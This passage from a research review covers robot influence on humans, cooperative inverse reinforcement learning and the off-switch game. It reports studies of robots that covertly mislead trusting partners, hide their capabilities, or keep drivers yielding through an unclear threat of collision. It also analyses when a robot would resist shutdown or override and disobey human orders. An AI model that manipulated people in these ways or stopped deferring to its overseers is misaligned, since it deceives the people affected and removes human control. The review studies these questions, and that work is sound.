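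Here $C_R^{\text{self}}$ is the car's ordinary cost, $C_H$ is the cost to the human driver, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what her cost would have been in some alternative situation. The weight $\lambda_c$ sets how courteous the car is. A merge that raises the driver's cost from 10 to 14 adds a penalty of $4\lambda_c$ to the car's cost, but one that lowers her cost to 8 earns no bonus. Sun and colleagues chose this asymmetry because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

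They considered three alternatives: the robot car isn't there, it does everything it can to help the human driver, or it carries on as before. Suppose a driver wants to turn right as a robot car approaches from her left. She loses 1 point if she turns at once and 5 if she waits. A car that makes her wait leaves her 4 points worse off than if it were absent or helpful, but no worse off than if it had carried on as before, because she would have had to wait then too. In simulation, the robot car yielded under the first two alternatives and went first under the third.

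Carroll and colleagues run into the same problem when they try to define harm. To say that someone is worse off, we have to choose what to compare her situation with, and that choice can determine whether we count her as harmed.

In simulated lane changes, a more courteous robot car left a larger gap when it merged ahead of a human driver, and she braked less. When she was driving slightly faster, the car merged behind her instead. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the robot car's lane, so it had to use the oncoming lane to get past. A very courteous car backed up to stop the car behind it from overtaking, so that the oncoming human driver could pass undisturbed. This inconvenienced the people in the car it blocked, which the formula didn't take into account.

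Sun and colleagues then tested whether human drivers are courteous in this sense. They used 100 of 153 recorded lane changes from Interstate 80 in California to learn two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without. On the other 53, the paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to what the human drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind.

A purely selfish planner merged more aggressively than human drivers did, which weakens the claim that a merging car only does what human drivers do. It is less clear that the drivers were being considerate, because leaving room also protects a driver from being hit from behind, and the selfish cost function had only a simple measure of distance from other cars. The researchers doubt that a car should simply copy the human balance between courtesy and self-interest.

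The courtesy term addresses harm but not covertness, so a car that uses it could still test a driver without her knowledge, as long as it didn't inconvenience her much.

### Robots that profit from trust

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a robot that knows a person's objective while she has to guess the robot's. In the paper's model, a trusting person assumes that the robot acts as though she already knew its objective, so she learns from its actions without suspecting that it chose them to influence her.

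In one example, a robot and a person set a table in two steps. At each step, one of them can bring up to two plates. Both gain a point for every plate on the table, and each loses $\theta u^2$ points for bringing $u$ plates in one step. The robot's $\theta$ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25, but she doesn't know the robot's.

Bringing two plates is better than bringing one if $2-4\theta > 1-\theta$, which means $\theta$ is below 1/3. A robot with $\theta = 0.2$ that wasn't trying to influence her would therefore bring two plates each time. If it brings only one, a trusting person concludes that its $\theta$ is between 1/3 and 1, since above 1 it wouldn't bring any. If she initially considered every value from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, her average estimate is now 2/3. She decides that carrying plates is hard for the robot and brings two herself.

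| | Plates from robot | Plates from person | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot doesn't exploit her uncertainty | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot misleads her | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The bluff benefits any robot whose $\theta$ is above 1/7, because $3-\theta$ is greater than $4-8\theta$. A fully rational person would know this, so she would learn less from the single plate. With the same starting belief, her estimate would be 4/7, still high enough for the bluff to work. But if she had begun fairly confident that carrying was easy for the robot, one plate wouldn't convince her otherwise, and the robot would have to bring all four. A trusting person with that starting belief would still fall for the bluff and score 2 points instead of 4.

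This robot meets all four criteria, and it also subverts her reason. Unlike the deceptive arm, it has no term in its objective that rewards a false belief. It misleads her because its objective differs from hers and rewards doing less work, and because it can predict what she will infer.

Misleading someone doesn't always leave her worse off. In a simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table toward a goal, and the robot first pulled it the wrong way to convince her to take over. Over the whole task, both did better on their own objectives than when the robot didn't try to influence her. She had started out greatly underestimating how heavily the robot's objective penalized effort, so the pull may have partly corrected her mistake.

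Losey and Sadigh also had ten people use a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped. The researchers designed the other to unbalance the pendulum at the start so that people would get more involved. People did significantly more of the work with the second robot ($p < .001$), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time ($p < .05$).

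Participants' average agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale, even though that was one of its aims. But they rated their understanding of the two robots about equally (5.45 for the helpful one and 5.05 for the other, $p = .38$). This suggests the influence was covert, since people didn't seem to notice that they had misread the robot. The study was small, and the robot followed a simple rule inspired by the trust model instead of computing the best plan.

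The researchers suggest using such robots in rehabilitation, where too much help can stop patients from making an effort. A patient could agree beforehand to let the robot hold back help without knowing exactly when it would do so. Under Carroll and colleagues' distinction, her agreement would bring the robot's influence closer to persuasion.

### When a robot hides something from its own teammate

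A robot may also leave a person ignorant when both want the same thing. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies teams in which the robot and the person share a reward, but the person doesn't know how capable the robot is.

Suppose a person and a robot have five steps to reach one of two blocks, the nearer worth 1 point and the farther worth 2. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot can help with either block, and an 80% chance that it can only move toward the nearer one. She expects 0.4 points if she commits to the farther block, so she heads for the nearer one. A capable robot then does best by helping her get there, which means moving exactly as a limited robot would, so she never finds out which kind she has.

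In this example, the result depends on her learning slowly. If she could identify the robot after one step, she could start toward the farther block and still have time to turn back if the robot didn't follow. She would then average 1.2 points. In the researchers' simulations, hiding the robot's type was the best plan more often when people learned slowly or the interaction was short.

They compared this robot with a transparent one, which got a bonus for revealing its type. In an online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car with each robot and earned significantly more with the one that hid its type ($p < .05$). Another 13 people took turns with a robot arm to build towers of six blocks. They identified the arm's type correctly 48% of the time when the arm hid it and 75% when the arm was transparent, but again earned more when the arm hid its type ($p < .001$). They had no clear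 preference between the two versions.

The scoring in the tower task favoured the robot that hid its type. The team gained half a point when both partners chose the same block and lost half a point when they didn't, and this robot was easy to match because it chose the same blocks whatever its type. The transparent robot gave up some of the team's score to teach people its type, but they had little time to use that knowledge. The experiments therefore show that transparency can lower a team's score in short tasks, but not that people generally do better when they know less.

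I wouldn't call this robot manipulative. In the example with two blocks, it moves toward the nearer block because that helps the team, and it would do the same if the person couldn't see it moving. Her ignorance is a side effect, whereas the robot with the plates gained from the person's mistake.

### Robots that keep people guessing

People can protect themselves from some kinds of influence by learning how a robot behaves, as the drivers did when they stopped yielding to the merging car. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to preserve a robot's influence even as people learn. They tried adding random noise to its movements, rewarding it for varying them, and rewarding it for keeping people uncertain about its objective. They note that designers typically want robots to reveal their intentions, but they propose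 the opposite, writing that robots "may mislead humans".

The third method hides whether the robot cares about avoiding a collision. Suppose a driver gains 5 points by passing the robot car and loses 100 if they crash. She should pass only if the chance that the car won't give way is below about 5%. She will soon learn to pass if the car gives way every time, but she will keep yielding if it sometimes seems willing to hit her, even if it would always have stopped.

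The researchers tested the methods on five kinds of simulated driver. Two imitated people's behavior in their first four and last four highway encounters with the car in the earlier driving study. The car that hid its objective slowed every kind of driver significantly more than the car with the standard planner or the one with added noise. The drone that varied how close people came before it yielded used the same method.

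This makes the merging car much more manipulative by the covertness criterion, because it now relies on the other driver not finding out whether it would stop. The original car relied on her seeing it and braking. The new version also resembles coercion, because she yields to a threat of collision that the car might not carry out.

Sagheb and colleagues (2025) warn that uncontrolled influence could harm people, such as by making drivers more aggressive. But they still used their long-term planner for a robot that received more reward when it slowed people down. The same planner could help if the robot were rewarded for keeping a reckless driver at a safe speed. The driver might still object if the car did this by keeping her unsure whether it would hit her.

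## How did cooperative inverse reinforcement learning reuse this mathematics?

Whether an influence-aware planner helps or harms people depends largely on the reward function its designers give it. Choosing that function is hard even for designers who mean well. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two examples to introduce the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, without considering that this would include his food. A vacuum robot that earns a point for each bit of dirt it picks up earns the most by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

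In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches people and infers their reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in this approach. A robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for her. The method also assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. Someone making coffee efficiently doesn't open the cupboard where she keeps the spare beans, but she might if she knew a robot was trying to learn the job.

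### One reward function, known to one player

In the two-player game that Dragan used for robot planning, the human and the robot had separate reward functions. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, gives them the same one:

$$r_R = r_H = r(x, u_H, u_R; \theta)$$

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and of the reward parameters $\theta$, from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees $\theta$, which then stays fixed. At each step, both players see the state of the world, choose their actions, collect the same reward and see what the other player did. Their actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Both try to maximize

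$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(x^t, u_H^t, u_R^t; \theta)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot's strategy can use only the states and actions it has seen, so collecting a reward doesn't tell it what $\theta$ is.

A robot that knows more about $\theta$ can earn more reward for both players, so teaching and learning are useful even though this formula has no explicit term for them.

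Economists study a similar problem, in which an employer designs incentives for a worker with her own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine differs from this worker because it fails to serve people only when it doesn't know what they want. This is true by definition in their model. It was not true of the plate-carrying robot that misled its partner, because that robot's $\theta$ differed from its partner's.

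### Why a belief about θ is enough

Finding the best strategies for two players with private information is usually very hard, because each player keeps making observations that the other can't see. In CIRL, the only private information is $\theta$, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$.

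At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "fetch the teapot if you want tea, and wait if you want coffee". The human applies the rule to $\theta$, which only she knows. Her action is evidence about $\theta$, so the coordinator uses it to update its belief with Bayes' rule.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of an agent that must plan without seeing the whole state. The coordinator can't see which combination of world state and $\theta$ is the true one. If the world has 100 states and $\theta$ has 3 possible values, there are 300 combinations, however long the game lasts.

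It follows that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, and the human uses these and $\theta$. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the human wants coffee. If the kitchen is in the same state, the same plan is best whether the robot learned this from one clear action or from five vague ones.

The problem can still be very hard to solve. The reduction also assumes that the two players agree on their strategies before the human learns $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement, and they leave it to later work to explain how two independent players would arrive at matching strategies.

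### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's main example, the human acts once and then the robot acts once. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Someone who thinks only about her own step makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5. Its best action is the one that suits the average of these values, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

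Now suppose $\theta = 0.49$. The human slightly prefers staples, but she would much rather have 50 of each than 90 staples.

| Human makes | Reward now | Robot then makes | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 points to teach the robot something worth 4.10 points.

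Making two staples leads to a total reward of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each leads to 51. The two are equal when $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips when $\theta$ is above $51/92$, or about 0.554. Even if the robot realizes she is teaching this way, its best response to one of each is still to make 50 of each, so neither player would gain by changing strategy.

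The example proves that acting like an expert can be the wrong way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, however, teaching raises the total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.27, because it changes her action in just 11% of cases. That is nearly all of the possible improvement, since a robot that knew $\theta$ from the start would bring the average to 69.28.

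### Showing a robot around a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a larger simulated task. For the first half of the task, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid while the robot learned. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. Each square had several numerical features that measured how close it was to certain landmarks. The parameter $\theta$ specified how much each feature was worth.

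The expert human simply earned as much reward as possible. The instructive human chose a path $\tau$ by the rule

$$\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward she collects. The vector $\phi_\theta$ contains the totals that the robot would expect, on average, from someone whose reward parameters are $\theta$. The second term penalizes a path that doesn't match these totals, and $\eta$ sets how much weight she gives this penalty. In one example with two areas of high reward, the instructive human visited both. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

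The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features. They measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of $\theta$ instead of the true value, along with two measures of the error in the estimate. Instructive demonstrations were better on all three ($p < .0001$). On the two measures of error, the advantage was larger with 3 features, perhaps because there was less to teach.

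These results show what a teacher can achieve if she knows exactly how the robot learns. No people took part, and a real user would not know what feature totals the robot expects.

A further test varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. The robot did best when it assumed her actions were moderately noisy. It learns nothing from her actions if it treats them as random, and if it assumes she is perfectly rational, many reward functions predict the same path, so she cannot show which one is hers.

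### The robot becomes the observer

Like this human, Dragan and Srinivasa's legible robot had a goal that someone else needed to infer, and it could move less efficiently to make that goal clearer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite that work and call their own method "analogous", because both choose actions that help an observer reach the right conclusion. In their method, however, the human acts and the robot is the observer.

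| | Legible robot | Teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses informative actions | Robot | Human |
| Who draws the conclusion | Human | Robot |
| What the observer doesn't know | The robot's goal $G_R$ | The human's reward parameters $\theta$ |
| What the observer expects | Low-cost movements, with some noise | High-reward movements, with some noise |
| What the actor maximizes | $\text{Legibility}[\xi]-\lambda C[\xi]$ | $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$ |

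Each objective has one term for being informative and one for being efficient. To be more informative, the hand that swung wide of the wrong bottle travelled 7% farther, and the human with $\theta=0.49$ gave up 0.02 points.

Dragan and Srinivasa's informative term uses the observer's changing belief about the goal. The teaching rule's informative term uses the match between feature totals as a substitute for the robot's belief, which would take more computation to calculate.

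A legible robot's score rewards a correct belief directly. In the full CIRL game, a correct belief helps only by improving the robot's actions, so the human has no reason to teach something that could never affect them. Because CIRL swaps the roles of human and robot, the human now chooses actions for their effect on the robot's beliefs, which is part of the reason the model has no deceptive robot.

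### Teaching humans and pragmatic robots

When a person is trying to teach a robot, the robot can learn more by taking this into account. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) call a human pedagogic if she considers what the robot will learn from her actions, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets her actions with this in mind. A literal robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and assumes that she isn't trying to teach.

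Their human is noisily rational, but she chooses actions for what the team can eventually achieve. Let $Q(x,b,u_H,u_R;\theta)$ be the total reward the team can expect after these actions if the robot's current belief is $b$. Then

$$P(u_H\mid x,b,u_R,\theta)\propto e^{Q(x,b,u_H,u_R;\theta)/\beta}$$

$$b'(\theta)\propto P(u_H\mid x,b,u_R,\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

These formulas are circular because the human's choice depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and the robot's conclusion depends on how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues look for a rule for her choices and a rule for the robot's conclusions that are consistent with each other, starting at the last step of the task and working backwards.

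They also assume that the human sees the robot's action before she chooses hers. They justify this by arguing that people can usually predict a robot's next action from its beginning, citing Dragan and Srinivasa. The robot's side of the game therefore still relies on its movements being readable.

In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. At her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot doesn't make this inference from the same actions, so it fails to help her make soup.

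With four possible recipes, the simulated teams made the right meal this often:

| Noise in the human's choices ($\beta$) | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 | 71% | 100% |

A human and a robot may also settle on any of several conventions. Suppose a person uses a red and a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is that the red button asks for the red object, but if she expects the robot to fetch the blue object when she presses red, she should press red when she wants blue. People often converge on the most obvious convention, and Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will need to do the same.

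### A faster way to solve the game

The coordinator's rules make CIRL slow to solve, because each rule has to specify what the human would do for every possible $\theta$. With three human actions and four recipes, there are $3^4 = 81$ rules. Combining each rule with the robot's three actions gives 243 options at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the rules from the search. Because the human knows $\theta$ and sees everything the robot sees, the planner can calculate which action she would choose for each $\theta$ once it has computed how the robot would respond to each of her actions. It then has only the robot's three actions to search through. The same calculation works for a noisily rational human, whereas the original reduction required a perfectly rational one.

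In a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one took less than half a second with six.

In some solutions, the human signals by doing nothing. Suppose she wants either a sandwich, made from meat and bread, or a soup that also contains tomatoes. If she wants soup, she starts with tomatoes, the only ingredient not in the sandwich. If she wants a sandwich, she waits, since preparing bread or meat could suggest either meal. Waiting would be wasteful if she were cooking alone, but a pragmatic robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich.

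The benefit depends on whether people actually teach robots this way. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, teams succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human was teaching. Without teaching, the rate fell to about 70% if the human was otherwise rational and 40% if she was noisy. A small pilot study found encouraging signs that people do teach robots, but the researchers call it very preliminary.

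### What if the person isn't teaching?

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a teacher for a literal person or a literal person for a teacher. Suppose a robot watches someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement.

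When the person takes the pavement, a literal robot lowers its probability that grass is fine from 50% to one in three, while a pragmatic robot lowers it to zero. If grass was fine and she just happened to take the pavement, without meaning to teach, the pragmatic robot is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any game with a shared payoff. Let $H_0$ be a literal human, $R_0$ the robot that does best with her, $H_1$ a human who teaches $R_0$, and $R_1$ the robot that does best with $H_1$. If $U$ is the shared payoff, then

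$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best one for the human it assumes. The middle step holds because the teacher does at least as well with $R_0$ as the literal human does. So a pragmatic robot with a literal human is the worst combination, and it is safer to take a teacher literally than to treat a literal human as a teacher.

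They also tested both robots on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier study. Participants moved across a grid with tiles in three colours, and each colour could be safe or lose them points. Some knew that another person would learn from their path and that their bonus depended on how well the learner did. Even with these participants, the literal robot guessed the reward function correctly slightly more often than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't significant.

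One reason may be that not everyone who was supposed to teach did so. The teaching model fit only 70% of these participants better than the literal model did. In simulation, a similar mixture cut the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too. A model that predicted their paths better didn't help the robot infer their reward functions.

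Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one block, then the robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while Shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 25% probability to her wanting A. If she puts her block at the side, a literal robot raises this to 40%, because someone who wanted B might have done the same. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot raises the probability of B to 100% and puts its own block at the side, which also completes B.

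A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, because that would make her goal unambiguous. It therefore infers from a block at the side that she wants A. Signalling B doesn't hinder her, because both placements are equally good first steps toward B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that in games where the human can teach without hindering the task, one action can be enough to reveal what she wants, and the robot can compute the best strategy quickly.

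They argue that pragmatic robots give people more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate. If a quarter of people want A and the rest want B, the example gives these success rates:

| | Literal human | Teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 62.5% | 100% |

This is the order that Milli and Dragan's proof requires. The pragmatic robot does worse with literal humans because half of those who want B put their block at the side, and the robot then builds A. It does better than the literal robot overall if more than a third of people teach. This share may grow with experience, since a person who wants B can learn to put her block on top, whereas a person who wants A has nothing useful to learn with the literal robot.

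### A written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write a robot's reward function instead of demonstrating it, and they can forget things. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer tends to write a function that produces good behaviour in the setting she has in mind:

$$P(\text{written}\mid\text{intended})\propto \exp\left(\frac{\text{intended reward earned in that setting}}{\beta}\right)$$

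Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target while staying off the grass. She writes a reward function that gives 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and tries it on a map with no lava. The function would work equally well on that map whether she thought lava was terrible, harmless or wonderful, so the robot should treat the value she places on lava as unknown. If it plans for the worst reward function that is still plausible, it will go around any lava.

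The paper compares this to how people understand language. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we assume that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". In both cases, the observer considers why the other person chose that action or those words over the alternatives.

In simulation, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written function literally, even when it had no sensor designed to detect lava. Both robots did worse when the written function relied on software that sorted terrain into known types. The literal robot went wrong because the software could mistake lava for the target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to explain behaviour planned on terrain that the software had already sorted. Its caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers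 suggest that it ask the designer about such cases.

The 2017 method could represent only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this restriction for the intended reward, requiring only a starting belief that the robot can update at least approximately.

### Can these games scale up?

Researchers now often call CIRL games assistance games. Early examples had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan.

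A standard learning algorithm failed at this because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next actions, then used these predictions to search for good moves. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

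This success required a simpler version of the problem. The researchers built a model of human players by combining recordings of five people with planning, then trained the assistant to work well with that fixed model. The 2016 theory instead solves for a human and a robot who adapt to each other. Participants could also see a blueprint of the house, so they knew $\theta$ exactly, whereas people often have only a rough idea of what they want.

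In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let both players learn over many rounds. They give efficient algorithms whose average reward eventually reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the guarantee requires that these changes don't depend on what happened earlier in the game, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose actions change what the human wants.

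## What does the off-switch game show?

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to protect its off switch from people, even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish its job once it is off. Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game to address this problem. The game is based on the idea that if a robot is trying to satisfy someone whose wishes it is still learning, an attempt to switch it off is evidence that it has misjudged them.

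In 2015, Nate Soares and his co-authors had worked on the same problem by changing the robot's utility function, its score for each possible outcome. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In their own game, the robot is instead supposed to maximize the human's utility function but is unsure what that function is.

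### Act, ask or switch off

The robot is considering one action, which is worth $U_a$ to the human. She knows this value, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing her, or switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she either presses the off switch or allows the action. The game is meant to stand in for messier situations, including ones with deception, but it contains no deception itself. Both players receive the same payoff:

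| Robot's choice | If she would press the switch | If she would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Ask and wait | 0 | $U_a$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to ask, written $\Delta$, is the average value of asking minus the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}$$

Here $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U_a$.

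Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once yields $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ on average. A rational human allows the action only if it is good for her, so asking first yields $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$ on average. $\Delta$ is therefore $6-2=4$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by asking a rational human before it acts. The human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the robot keeps every gain and avoids every loss. Acting without asking risks the losses, and switching itself off gives up the gains. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is fairly confident. If an action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −10, the expected value is 9 for acting and 9.5 for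 asking.

The robot benefits because the human's decision depends on what the action is worth to her. Suppose instead that lightning cuts the robot's power 40% of the time, as often as the rational human would switch it off in the first example. Waiting now yields only 60% of 2, or 1.2, so the robot would do better to act before the storm.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, asking in the first example yields

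$$0.6(1-e)\times10-0.4e\times10=6-10e$$

Once the human's error rate $e$ exceeds 0.4, the robot expects less from deferring to her than the 2 points it expects from acting, so it stops deferring. The threshold is 0.4 because the robot would be wrong 40% of the time if it acted at once. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good stops deferring to anyone who errs more than 5% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can be nearly certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing so. The researchers think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

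"The Off-Switch Game" also analyses a noisily rational human, who allows an action worth $U_a$ with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U_a/\beta))$. She makes mistakes more often when less is at stake. With $\beta=10$, she decides wrongly about 27% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, and about 48% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. If the robot again thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is good, it asks her when the stakes are 10 but acts without asking when they are 1.

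When the robot's belief about $U_a$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the incentive has two parts:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first part is what the robot gains because she is more likely to allow better actions, and the second part is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty. With a rational human and $\mu=2$, $\Delta$ is about 3.07 when $\sigma$ is 10 and about 0.01 when $\sigma$ is 1.

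Real beliefs and mistakes need not follow these formulas. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot's best choice depends on just five numbers, whatever its belief and whatever pattern her mistakes follow. They are the probability $p$ that the action is good, the average gain $g$ if it is good, the average loss $l$ if it is bad, and the probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ that she decides correctly in each case. Asking is better than acting at once if

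$$(1-p)\,r_-\,l > p\,(1-r_+)\,g$$

The left side is the average loss she prevents by stopping bad actions, and the right side is the average gain she gives up by stopping good ones. Suppose an overcautious person stops 95% of bad actions but also 30% of good ones. In the first example, she prevents a loss of 3.8 and gives up a gain of 1.8, so the robot still asks her.

A robot that stops deferring may switch itself off instead of overriding the human. If the bad outcome in the first example were worth −100 points instead of −10, acting at once would yield −34 and asking would yield $6-46e$, where $e$ is the human's error rate. Switching off yields 0, so the robot would switch itself off once the human erred more than about 13% of the time.

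### Can a robot be too uncertain?

Uncertainty about what the human wants makes the robot defer, but a designer who maximizes that uncertainty leaves the robot without the information it needs to propose anything useful.

Suppose a robot can propose one of two dinners, each worth either +10 or −10. The evidence gives the first an 80% chance of being worth +10 and the second a 20% chance. A robot that uses this evidence proposes the first dinner to a rational human and averages 8. It would have averaged 6 by cooking that dinner without asking, so $\Delta$ is 2. A robot that ignores the evidence gives each dinner a 50% chance of being worth +10. Its $\Delta$ is 5, but it chooses between the dinners at random and averages only 5. If there were ten dinners, one with an 80% chance of being worth +10 and nine with a 20% chance, it would average 2.6.

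Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same tradeoff when a designer makes a robot treat evidence about its customers as less reliable than it is. The robot becomes more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss in usefulness is larger when it has more actions to choose from. It is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

### Should a robot obey every order?

Deferring also has a downside when the human is wrong and the robot knows better. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. As in CIRL, only the human knows the reward parameters $\theta$, but here her orders are sometimes mistaken.

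"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot learns what she wants and eventually follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although her mistakes also slow its learning.

This result assumes that the robot knows which features of an outcome can matter to her. Suppose a robot judges bread only by its sweetness and assumes that she wants either the sweetest loaf or the least sweet one. She orders the second sweetest of three loaves because it is the only one without nuts. No value of $\theta$ explains this order, so the robot concludes that she has made a mistake and buys another loaf.

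In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct features, but still did better than a robot that followed every order. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

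They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot estimates $\theta$ by picking the value that makes the human's orders most probable. It will obey the first order it receives whenever some $\theta$ makes that order the best choice. It can therefore start with a trial period in which it obeys every order and checks whether it would have done so had that order come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

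### Mistakes in the robot's own program

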